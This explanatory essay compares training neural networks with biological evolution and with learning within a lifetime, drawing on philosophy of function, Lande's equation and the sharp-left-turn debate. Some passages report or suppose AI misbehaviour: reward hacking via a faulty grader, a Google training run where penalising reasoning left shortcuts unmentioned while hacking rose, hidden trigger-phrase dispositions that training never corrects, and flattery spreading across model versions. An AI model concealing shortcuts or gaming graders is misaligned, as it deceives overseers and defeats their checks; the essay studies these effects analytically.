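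The population here mostly serves to estimate a gradient. Suppose that a copy of the model with one parameter raised by 0.1 scores 0.6, and a copy with that parameter lowered by 0.1 scores 0.4. The procedure estimates a slope of 0.2/0.2 = 1, moves the parameter up a little, and discards both copies. The worse copy contributes as much to the move as the better one, because the slope is calculated from both scores, whereas an animal that dies without offspring contributes no genes to the next generation.

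### Can something have a function without reproducing?

Under Neander's strict definition, a circuit that arose in a single ordinary training run has no function. But the clock-arithmetic circuit seems to be in the network because of what it does, which was Wright's original idea of a function.

The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a generalised selected effects theory that would allow such functions. As Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, the theory drops the requirement of reproduction, so something can gain a function by lasting longer than others in a population because of one of its effects. Garson applies this to synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A developing brain forms more synapses than it keeps. If one synapse outlasts another because it helped the animal to see, then helping the animal to see is its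 function, even though neither synapse copied itself.

But stones on a beach also survive at different rates. Waves grind soft stones into sand sooner than hard ones, and nobody thinks the function of the remaining stones' hardness is to resist waves. David Hull and two colleagues defined selection in 2001 as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment. Their definition excludes the stones because they do not copy themselves, but it excludes Garson's synapses for the same reason. Garson answers that the stones are not a population in the relevant sense, because the loss of a soft stone does not help the hard stone next to it. Synapses compete, so one can survive at another's expense.

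The clock-arithmetic circuit meets this standard fairly well. The circuit and the memorised answers were two ways of doing the same sums, and Nanda and colleagues penalised large parameters during training, so keeping both increased the penalty. Under Garson's theory, we can therefore say that the circuit's function is to add correctly.

A circuit without a rival is a harder case. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a configuration of weights has a function fixed by its role in lowering the loss, because configurations that reduce error are "more likely to be retained". They do not think it matters that training adjusts weights in a definite direction while mutation is random. Godfrey-Smith's account supports them on this point, but it is also unclear what the retained configuration competed with, since gradient descent never builds most of the alternatives. The network's own earlier settings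 don't seem to count as competitors, because they are successive states of one network, much as a child's heights at five and six belong to one child and are not two members of a population.

Nicholas Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows an outcome to be a function even if there were no rivals. The system must produce the outcome reliably in a range of circumstances, and something must have stabilised it. Learning from feedback can do this, as can natural selection or a contribution to the organism's own survival. A child who keeps missing a cup and adjusting her reach eventually gets hold of it reliably. Her earlier successes help to explain why she now reaches as she does, so getting hold of the cup is a function of her reaching. The stones have no such history of adjustment in response to results.

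Trained networks most readily count as having functions under this theory. If reward for correct sums made a network reliably add correctly, adding correctly is one of its functions, and the adding circuit's function is what it contributes to that. This is true no matter how many other circuits the network had.

### Functions derived from the training procedure

Roloff defends the philosopher Ruth Millikan's older account of how new things can have functions. Suppose that selection favoured a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism because it matched the animal's skin to whatever it was sitting on. (Roloff notes that the real function may have more to do with signalling.) A chameleon on an unusual sofa might then turn a colour that none of its ancestors had. Although that colour has no history of selection, it has a derived function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism's function is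 to hide the animal by changing its colour.

In another example, a honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is. A particular dance may have the function of sending other bees to a spot to the southeast, even if no earlier dance sent bees there. Roloff thinks the same reasoning explains how people can have concepts of things that played no part in human evolution, such as democracy or microwave ovens, since the mechanisms that form concepts may have the function of producing concepts of whatever a person encounters.

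Derived functions always need a producer that has a function of its own. For a circuit, the producer is the training procedure. Roloff counts tools such as cameras among the things whose function is to produce something that matches something else, and engineers have copied gradient descent from one project to the next because it works. If its function is to make networks score well on whatever objective they are given, then the objective plays the part of the sofa, and a circuit has the derived function of helping its network to score well on that objective. The circuit needs neither ancestors nor rivals. If the procedure had no function, however, the circuit would have none on this theory. (Designers might supply functions in another way, through their intentions.)

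The theories can also disagree about which function a circuit has. Garson and David Papineau discuss drugs such as nicotine, which release dopamine directly and so strengthen the neural connections that led to taking them. On Garson's theory, these connections can gain the function of getting the drug. Garson and Papineau thought Millikan's theory could not give them this function. Roloff replies that the connections still have derived functions, because Millikan allows for products that arise in only roughly the normal way, as she must if a false belief is still to count as a belief.

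Suppose a faulty grading program gives full marks to any answer that ends with a certain phrase, and reinforcement learning strengthens a circuit that adds the phrase. On Shea's theory, and on Garson's if the circuit displaced a rival, the circuit's function is to add the phrase. On Millikan's theory, whether the circuit performs its function depends on the function of the training procedure. It does if the procedure's function is to raise scores, but if the procedure's function is to produce networks that answer questions well, the circuit fails to perform its function, much as a false belief does.

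Even if every circuit has a function, the network as a whole need not have one. Suppose a handle for turning a cog, a cog for turning a blade, and a blade came loose from other devices and happened to fall together into something that opens cans. Each part would keep its function, but the new device would not be for opening cans, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it to do that. Likewise, a whole network can have an end only if it has a history as a whole, such as being rewarded for what the whole network did.

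### Who benefits?

Biologists often ask both what a trait is for and who benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates several questions that people debating selection have tended to conflate. Hull, for instance, distinguished things that are copied from things whose interactions with the environment affect what gets copied. In human evolution, the first are genes and the second are usually organisms. Richard Dawkins held that traits evolve for the benefit of genes, because genes can last for ages as copies while organisms die.

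*Evolution and Natural Selection* rejects Hull's division into two roles, on the grounds that Lewontin's conditions need only one kind of thing that varies, inherits and reproduces. On either view, a gene's effects can explain why that gene has more copies. In an extreme example, a fly's X chromosome destroys sperm carrying a Y, and so spreads even though it harms the fly.

A circuit instead persists because its effects lower a loss, such as the error in predicting the next word, and this loss need not have anything to do with the circuit. A gene that made animals healthier but never got into their sperm or eggs would disappear when its bearers died, whereas a circuit that lowers the loss can stay in its network without getting into another one. But its past usefulness doesn't protect it. The memorised sums had given Nanda and colleagues' network a perfect score on its training examples,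 and training still removed them once the network had a better method.

A circuit has no relatives, and neither does a network from a single ordinary training run, so most of what biologists could mean by the interests of a lineage doesn't apply to them. Hamilton's rule, for example, compares what an animal loses by helping with what its relatives gain. Selection can explain why a ground squirrel might take risks for its sisters, but it can't explain in the same way why such a network would protect its copies or favour its successors, because the network has no ancestors that left more copies by doing so. A network might still do these things, perhaps because it learned to imitate people who protect their own kind, or because staying in operation helps it to achieve something else.

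There are two partial exceptions. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where a network's behaviour affects which situations it meets during training. If a disposition kept the network out of situations where it would lose reward, training would have fewer chances to correct the disposition, which would persist partly for that reason. This can only happen if avoiding those situations doesn't itself lose the network much reward.

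The other exception is selection among model versions and in population-based training, where parameters do get copied. Suppose users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so its developer builds the next three models from it. Flattery has then helped spread the parameters that produce it, and we can say it benefits the lineage in roughly the way a gene's effects benefit the gene. But this selection covers only a handful of generations, chosen partly on price, which is far fewer than shaped animals. It also wouldn't follow that any of these chatbots wants successors, since users would choose a flattering chatbot whether or not it wanted successors.

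## What changes when every parameter gets its own correction?

A developer who builds a new model from a popular chatbot keeps all of its parameters, including any that made it worse. Natural selection works in much the same way on an animal's genes. A hare that outruns a fox may pass on genes for bad teeth along with genes for speed, because its survival improves the chances of every gene it carries.

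Suppose a gene that gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring sits on the same chromosome as one that gives them 2 per cent fewer. While the two stay together, both spread by about 3 per cent per generation. Sex can separate them by shuffling genes into new combinations, but if they lie close together, this may happen in only one birth in a thousand. The harmful gene starts to decline only once the two have been separated in enough animals. Gradient descent doesn't need such a separation, because a procedure called backpropagation works out a separate correction for each parameter at every step.

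### Backpropagation

A small example network has only two weights, which are parameters that multiply a signal. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. If x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, then h = 1 and y = 3. If the correct output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(y − 2)², then L = 0.5.

Changing w₁ affects the loss only by changing h, which changes y. The chain rule of calculus gives the whole effect as the product of the effects along the way. Backpropagation calculates them starting from the loss:

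- ∂L/∂y = y − 2 = 1
- ∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y × h = 1 × 1 = 1
- ∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y × w₂ = 1 × 3 = 3
- ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × x = 3 × 2 = 6

With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ falls by 0.06 and w₂ by 0.01. The output drops from 3 to about 2.63, and the loss from 0.5 to about 0.20.

An engineer could also measure these slopes by nudging one weight at a time and running the network again, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs for every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs, because the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it.

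A weight's correction still depends on the rest of the network. If w₁ were −0.5 and w₂ were −3, the output and the loss would be the same, but the derivative for w₁ would be −6, so training would raise w₁ instead of lowering it. Similarly, whether a gene is useful can depend on an animal's other genes.

### By-products of selection

Parents often pass on traits together, either because one gene affects several traits (pleiotropy) or because the genes for those traits lie close together on a chromosome. *From Toys to Games* points out that pleiotropy can make two traits evolve in parallel even if only one of them helps organisms survive and reproduce.

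An equation named after the biologist Russell Lande predicts how much the average of each trait will change in one generation:

response = Gβ.

The selection gradient β lists how strongly fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variation in the population, with the variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. The covariance between two traits is high if animals with genes for more of one tend to have genes for more of the other.

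Suppose selection favours the first of two traits and opposes the second, with β = (2, −1), and that G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The responses are

- first trait: 1 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2
- second trait: 0.8 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0.6.

The second trait increases although selection acts against it. Its own gradient would have lowered it by 1, but selection on the first trait raises it by 1.6 because the two traits covary strongly. If their covariance were below 0.5, the second trait would decrease.

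Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, found what looks like a real case in *Brassica rapa*, a relative of mustard. In each of three cages, bumblebees visited some of 36 plants, and the researchers sowed the next generation in proportion to how many seeds each plant had produced. After nine generations, the plants were taller and gave off more of several scents. For three of these scents, including α-farnesene, the estimated selection gradient was negative. The bees seem to have disliked these three scents, but the scents increased because selection favoured height and other traits that share genes with them.

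Lande's equation correctly predicted the changes in height and in nine of the twelve scents, while predictions that ignored the covariances mostly failed. The evidence for any single scent is weaker because Zu and colleagues used some gradients that were not statistically significant. The equation also predicted poorly when hoverflies pollinated the plants instead of bumblebees. This may be partly because these plants evolved to fertilise themselves more often, which can change G.

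In a longer experiment, described in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (2023), Mallard, Afonso and colleagues kept three populations of tiny worms in increasingly salty conditions for 50 generations. They could predict the overall direction in which the worms' movement and body size evolved, but some individual traits evolved in the opposite direction to the one selection favoured. About three quarters of the worms' genetic variation lay along a single combination of traits, which only partly matched the combination that selection favoured.

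### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* helps to describe these by-products. There is selection *for* a property if having it causes success in survival and reproduction, and selection *of* a kind of thing if the process makes that kind more common, whatever the cause. Evolving Thoughts' *does teleology hang on in venice* quotes Sober's explanation from his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*.

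Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's retelling, which Sober quotes, a filter with round holes sorts round marbles from square ones. All the round marbles are red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles get through, so there is selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness, since a round green marble would also have passed.

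Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in a 2010 book, to which Sober replied. They argued, roughly, that two traits that always occur together spread together, and that natural selection has no mind to prefer one of them. But a filter doesn't need a mind to let marbles through because of their shape. The difference is in what causes the marbles to pass, and we can test it with a marble that is round but not red.

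In Lande's equation, β estimates which traits there is selection for, and Gβ predicts which traits there will be selection of. The estimate can be wrong if researchers don't measure a trait that matters. If bees preferred tall mustard plants for some unmeasured quality of their petals, β would wrongly indicate selection for height. Selected-effect functions depend on selection for a trait, so if the bees did dislike α-farnesene, attracting bees is not the function of the plants' extra α-farnesene.

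Backpropagation does not remove this difficulty, because it can give credit to several features that occur together. Suppose the agent in the maze with red doors scores each object as a × (how much it looks like a door) + b × (how red it is), and training pushes the score of red doors towards 1. Looking like a door registers as 1, while redness is more vivid and registers as 2. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. A red door then scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, but a blue door scores only 0.2, and a red object that is not a door scores 0.8.

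Unlike the colour of the marbles, the weight on redness helped to lower the loss. Training strengthened it for this effect, so there was selection for it. But the reward was for reaching doors, and reaching a blue door would have earned it too. So we can say that the weight's function is to get the agent to doors, just as the function of a sweet tooth is to get energy, even though the agent now mostly pursues red things.

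### Behaviours that share parameters

Backpropagation can also produce by-products of the kind Lande's equation describes. For example, a network might have two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and two behaviours, with strengths f₁ = θ₁ and f₂ = 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. As before, training pushes f₁ up with a force of 2 and f₂ down with a force of 1.

Raising θ₁ helps through the first behaviour but hurts through the second, so its correction is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The correction to θ₂ is −0.6. After one step of size 1, f₁ is up by 1.2 and f₂ by 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6. The second behaviour increases even though each parameter moves by exactly its derivative. The numbers are the same as in the biological example.

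This isn't a coincidence. For any two outputs of a network, we can multiply together their derivatives with respect to each parameter and add up the products. Here this gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for the two behaviours, which was the covariance in G. The full table of these sums is called the neural tangent kernel, and *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) gives the general formula for how gradient descent moves a network's outputs through it. If J is the table of derivatives of outputs with respect to parameters, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, the kernel is

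K = JJᵀ.

Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives a similar formula for the covariances between an organism's traits,

G = JcJᵀ,

where J now contains the derivatives of traits with respect to genes, and c contains the variances and covariances of the genes themselves. K is what G would be if every gene varied equally and independently of the others. Both formulas assume small changes, for which the derivatives stay nearly constant.

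The two tables have different origins. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* notes that evolution produces the covariances in a population, while engineers choose the corresponding part of a learning algorithm. Selection can also use up the variation it needs. When Zu and colleagues bred from their ten tallest plants for three generations, the genetic variance in height fell to about 2.8 square centimetres, compared with about 23 in plants bred at random. A network's kernel doesn't depend on differences between individuals, so training can't use it up in this way, though the kernel can change as the parameters change.

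Coupling between behaviours can be useful, because a network in which training on one question had no effect on any other would only memorise answers. Teaching a model to refuse some dangerous requests is useful partly because the model then also refuses similar requests that nobody included in training.

Training can also reverse a by-product if the objective measures it. Suppose both behaviours start at 0, the first has a target of 2 and the second has a target of −1, and each push weakens as the behaviour nears its target. With very small steps, the second behaviour rises to about 0.16, then eventually falls to −1. But if training measures only the first behaviour, the second rises to 1.6 and stays there.

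### One reward for a long episode

Reinforcement learning often gives only one reward for a whole episode. A model might take thousands of steps to write a program and receive a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. If similar attempts earn 0.25 on average, every step in a successful attempt gets the same credit of +0.75, including the wrong turns. This credit is coarse, as it is when natural selection acts on whether a hare survives. Backpropagation still calculates an exact derivative for every parameter, but these are derivatives for making the whole sequence of steps more likely.

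Repeated attempts help separate useful steps from useless ones, much as shuffling helps separate genes. If the hopeful comment makes no difference, it should appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. But small samples can mislead. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and four contain the comment. By chance alone, at least three of the four attempts with the comment will succeed about 24 per cent of the time, and the update will then make the comment more common. These accidents tend to cancel out over many batches, but a useless habit that regularly accompanies success won't, because it gets credit each time.

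Engineers can assign credit more finely by scoring individual steps, or through temporal-difference learning, which uses predictions of later reward to give feedback along the way. When scoring steps, though, a grader may reward ones that only look useful.

### Dispositions that training never triggers

Suppose a network is disposed to behave differently when a certain phrase appears in its input. The network does this by adding v × g to its output y, where v is a parameter and g is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it isn't. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss L with respect to v is ∂L/∂y × g. If the phrase never appears during training, g is always 0, so v gets no correction from the loss, no matter how harmful the disposition would be.

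Selection doesn't correct unused traits, and training doesn't correct unused weights. But mutations tend to spoil an unused trait, as happened to the cat's sweet receptor, while an unused weight doesn't decay by itself. Developers often shrink all weights slightly at each step, but if the reduction is 0.001 per cent per step, an unused weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

Real networks rarely keep a disposition in a single separate weight, so training on other inputs may strengthen or weaken the disposition through shared parameters. This is a side effect, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the result is good. We can't infer from a disposition's survival that it was useful in training. It may be left over from pretraining or be a by-product of something else.

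### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

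Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The parameters that produce the reasoning also help produce the solutions, so penalising mentions of shortcuts could also have reduced the shortcuts themselves. In this run, the penalty evidently didn't reduce shortcuts enough to outweigh whatever was making them more common. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

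Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring no longer included the model's thoughts. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The reason shortcuts became more common is less clear, since a model rewarded for shortcuts may take more of them with or without a penalty on its reasoning.

The comparison is like trying a green round marble in Sober's filter. There was selection for leaving out talk of shortcuts because leaving it out avoided the penalty, so we can say that the model's silence is for avoiding the penalty. Biologists can seldom be so precise about a trait, because they can't rerun its evolution with one pressure removed. Engineers can rerun training without a particular reward, and they can record which examples produced each correction to each parameter. If training triggered and scored a disposition,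 these methods can provide good evidence of which effect training favoured. The record of corrections is less informative if one reward covered thousands of steps. A disposition that arose as a by-product may not be for anything.

We also can't tell whether the model was trying to hide anything just from knowing that its silence served to avoid a penalty. It might have recognised that mentioning a shortcut would reduce its reward, or it might simply have become less likely to write certain words, and either would have avoided the penalty.

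## Is training more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime?

When Google's model mentioned a shortcut, the penalty changed the parameters that had helped to produce the mention. A hare that narrowly escapes a fox keeps the same genes, but its brain changes, and it may avoid the field where it met the fox. Training may therefore be more like the hare's learning than like the evolution of its ancestors.

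### Three tiers

On this view, animals get their values in three stages. Evolution shapes a genome. The genome builds a brain with a reward system, which marks some experiences as good or bad, and a learning rule, which changes the brain in response. Learning during the animal's life then produces its habits, skills and values. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes evolution as a slow process that changes the internal reward function, among other things, and learning as a fast one that adjusts behaviour to get more pleasure and less pain.

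All three stages contribute to a child's love of the local bakery. Selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet things, and the child was born with that liking. But the child had to learn about the bakery itself, because genes don't carry information about particular bakeries.

Psychologists call inborn rewards, such as sweetness, primary rewards. Things that predict a primary reward, such as the smell of a bakery, can become rewarding too, and these are called secondary rewards. Reinforcement learning programs often do something similar by learning a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.

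### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this picture into a formula. They asked which reward function evolution should give an animal if all that counts is fitness. Their answer is

r* = argmax E[F(h)].

Here h is the whole history of an animal that lives in some environment and learns from the reward function r. F gives that history a fitness score, and E averages the score over the environments the animal might be born into. "Argmax" picks the r with the highest average. The animal never learns from F, which is used only to choose r.

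Singh and colleagues tried this out in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated animal gained one point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water gave no fitness at all, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat, and a drink lasted about ten steps on average. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, giving the animals 75,000 steps to learn under each. This one produced the highest fitness:

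| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | +1.0 | +0.5 |

A hungry animal gets 0.04 less reward if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst in hungry animals. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made animals so keen to avoid thirst that they ate too rarely.

In these experiments, water matters to fitness only because drinking helps the animal eat, but the animal finds relief from thirst rewarding in itself. An animal rewarded only for food could also have learned to drink, because with unlimited experience the learning rule finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it has. So the thirst penalty probably helps by making learning faster, and a different learner might do best with a different penalty.

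In another experiment, the food was in boxes, and an animal had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than the other situations a hungry animal could be in. Animals with this reward function therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and were ready when food appeared. Animals with a purely fitness-based reward began to learn this only halfway through their lives. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play.

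In both experiments, the reward function reflected what was true in every environment, such as the fact that food comes in boxes. Each animal learned where its own boxes were.

The researchers found these reward functions by trying every option on a list, but a search at this level can also follow a gradient. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function and used it to improve the reward function. So we can't tell which level training belongs to from the fact that it follows a gradient.

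### An early simulation of evolution and learning

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution with learning in a simulation. Their simulated animals lived among plants, trees and carnivores, and each had two small neural networks. An action network controlled the animal's movement, and an evaluation network rated how good its situation was. Animals inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during life. If a move led to a higher-rated situation, the animal became more likely to repeat that move.

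The evaluation network therefore served as an inborn reward system. An animal that inherited a high rating for carnivores would have learned to approach them, and would have died sooner the better it learned. The animal had no way to question such ratings, though selection could remove them.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others, but they published no statistical tests and few of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 4,000 times for each kind of population, stopping every run after 2,000 steps.

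| Population | Average survival in steps | Still alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Evolution and learning together did best again, but most of the benefit came from learning. Evolution alone did slightly worse than moving at random. This may be partly because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time, and the researchers had to guess some of the original settings. When they replaced the networks with short lists of rules, the combination again did best, followed by learning alone.

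### The case for lifetime learning

The usual two-tier mapping from evolution to AI, as Hubinger and colleagues drew it, puts gradient descent in the place of natural selection. CuriousApe11 (2023) questioned this comparison in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. Natural selection shaped the brain's structure, starting state and learning rule. Gradient descent is itself a learning rule, and engineers choose it along with the network's structure and starting state. So it seems more natural to compare gradient descent with the brain's learning rule.

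The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, had already argued for this comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The two ways of lining up the terms are:

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
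| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers designing the training program |
| Genome | Parameters | Training program, including the reward function |
| Lifetime learning | What the network works out while running | Gradient descent |
| An adult's values | Goals the network forms while running | Goals stored in the parameters |

One of Byrnes's reasons is that people, he thinks, must learn nearly all of what they know. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, has more than 100 trillion connections between its cells, though he concedes that we can't simply convert connections into gigabytes. Neural networks are similar. A training program is fairly short, but gradient descent sets every parameter of the network, and 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes.

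Another reason is that people invented gradient descent and the other learning methods in use, so in Byrnes's version of the analogy engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes thinks automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run and works on fairly simple principles. If each test took months, an automated search could try only a few designs, and engineers would do better to study the results and think.

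Some researchers dispute the biology behind this. In an answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes acknowledges a rival school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If they are right, evolution specified more of what people want, so a comparison that ignores evolution misses more of the explanation.

### What happens to everything a generation learns?

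Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also prefers to compare training to learning within a lifetime. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted event in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time while their brains changed little.

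Quintin Pope thinks this happened because evolution wastes almost everything that animals learn, since genes don't pass on what an animal learned in its lifetime. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once. Culture then let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

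Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters that the last one left, so earlier learning isn't lost in this way. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable reserve of lost learning to draw on. Developers do train many new models from scratch, as he admits, but each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest.

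Pope also argues that the difference in behaviour between modern people and their distant ancestors doesn't show what one trained network will do in a new situation. Writers on AI sometimes treat humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another, where it stopped pursuing fitness. In his view, modern people learned their values in the modern world, so they and their ancestors are like two networks that the same program trained on different data.

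Pope's argument works better for a love of video games than for a love of sugar. People are born liking sweetness, so this part of the reward system formed in one environment and now operates in another. The argument applies to the values that people build on top of their inborn rewards.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputed the biology. Animals pass on a lot besides their genes. Their young learn by being taught and by imitating, and they also receive useful microbes, chemical signals in the womb and structures such as beaver dams. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the cells respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that imitation could pass on a lot of information long before human culture. If so, the jump in human abilities can't simply have come from gaining a way to pass on learning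 that other animals lacked.

He suggests that culture may have mattered more as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and changed much faster than genes. On his account, something similar might happen among AI systems, and we don't understand the human case well enough to rule it out.

Kulveit's examples show that some of what an animal learns survives its death, but they don't show that much knowledge accumulates across generations. A young otter may learn from its mother how to open shellfish and later teach its own young, without any generation knowing more than the last. Pope could therefore give up the claim that everything an animal learns is lost when it dies and still argue that humans were unusual in building on what earlier generations knew.

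Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) raised different objections. Pope had argued that developers would repeat the human jump by the same mechanism only if they deliberately created an inner learner, gave it roughly a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process, and left it unsupervised. Mowshowitz replied that an inner learner could arise unintentionally, and that a much smaller advantage might be enough. He also found Pope's account of human values less reassuring than Pope did. If people's values depend on the details of what they learned from, then each new AI model, trained on new data by new methods, might also turn out differently.

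Mowshowitz also argued that the human case has to count as some evidence. If civilisation had grown slowly and people had turned out to care mainly about genetic fitness, we would surely have drawn the opposite lesson for AI.

Pope answered Mowshowitz that evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under the alternative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump ahead. If a human jump was 90 per cent likely given such a tendency and 10 per cent likely without it, seeing the jump should raise their estimate to 90 per cent. But if the way evolution wastes learning made a jump 90 per cent likely in either case, their estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Pope thinks we are in the second situation, but this requires being confident about what caused the jump, and Kulveit doubts that we can be.

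### Learning inside the context window

Kulveit also pointed out that if you explain something new to GPT-4, the explanation won't carry over to a new chat. So a language model can lose what it has learned, much as an animal does when it dies.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. In-context learning is learning from this text without changing the model's parameters. For example, if a user gives a model a few sentences in an invented language with their translations, it may be able to translate the next one. The model holds what it has learned in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing the text.

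Gradient descent has therefore built something that learns, as evolution did when it built brains. In another answer to CuriousApe11, Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution might be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn). Similarly, Byrnes thought in 2021 that the evolutionary analogy could plausibly work if training produced a network that already knew a great deal and could keep extending its knowledge on its own. He thought GPT-3 could do part of this, but that its limited context window prevented it from going on indefinitely.

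Long chains of reasoning make the inner tier larger. A model might write 100,000 words or word-pieces, trying and abandoning approaches to a problem, before it receives a single reward. By Pope's estimate, a human brain makes about 12,000 times as many updates as that in one generation. The steps are not really comparable, but the inner tier still seems much smaller than in biology. In 2023, Pope cited a method whose inner learning loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer one, and noted that later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner loop. Long reasoning differs because it improves the answers, which is why developers pay for it.

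A chain of reasoning still differs from an animal's life in two large ways. First, genes can't record what an animal thought, whereas training can adjust the probability of every word in a chain of reasoning, which is how the penalty in Google's run could act on the model's thoughts. Second, a model begins each conversation already knowing a great deal, while a baby, in Byrnes's view, has instincts but no web of knowledge about the world.

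Byrnes thought this would make it hard to train a network that learns well by itself. Suppose training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook in its context window. If the model already knows biology, it can answer without using the textbook, and the reward does little to improve its ability to learn from what it reads. Evolution didn't have this problem because a genome is far too small to contain the textbook. But a network can't know everything in advance either, so training on questions about unfamiliar documents can still reward learning from the context.

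In-context learning is important for explaining what a model knows and plans during a task. It can also give the model a temporary goal, such as fixing a bug a user has described. But the tendency to take on users' goals, and to refuse some, is mostly in the parameters. This tendency remains when a new conversation clears the bug from the model's context, so the model's lasting dispositions have to be explained mainly by gradient descent.

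### Developers who search for a reward

Gradient descent also takes place within an outer process, in which developers try different reward functions, data and settings, look at the resulting models, and keep the combinations they like. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) observes that the reward in reinforcement learning usually comes from a function that a person has programmed. In Singh and colleagues' formula, r is then the reward function that developers write, h is the training run, and F is whatever they judge the finished model by, so gradient descent corresponds to learning within one lifetime.

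This outer search is small compared with evolution. OpenAI explains in its report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, that extensive tuning isn't feasible for very large models, so it predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. A hundred trial runs that each used a thousandth of the final run's computation would together use a tenth of it. Evolution needed entire lives to test each small change to a genome.

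Unlike selection, developers can also think ahead. Pope objects to putting programmers in the place of evolution for a similar reason. What makes people choose a learning method has little to do with what makes genes spread. This is a good reason not to predict developers' choices from biology, but we can still use the formula, because Singh and colleagues deliberately left open how anyone finds the best reward.

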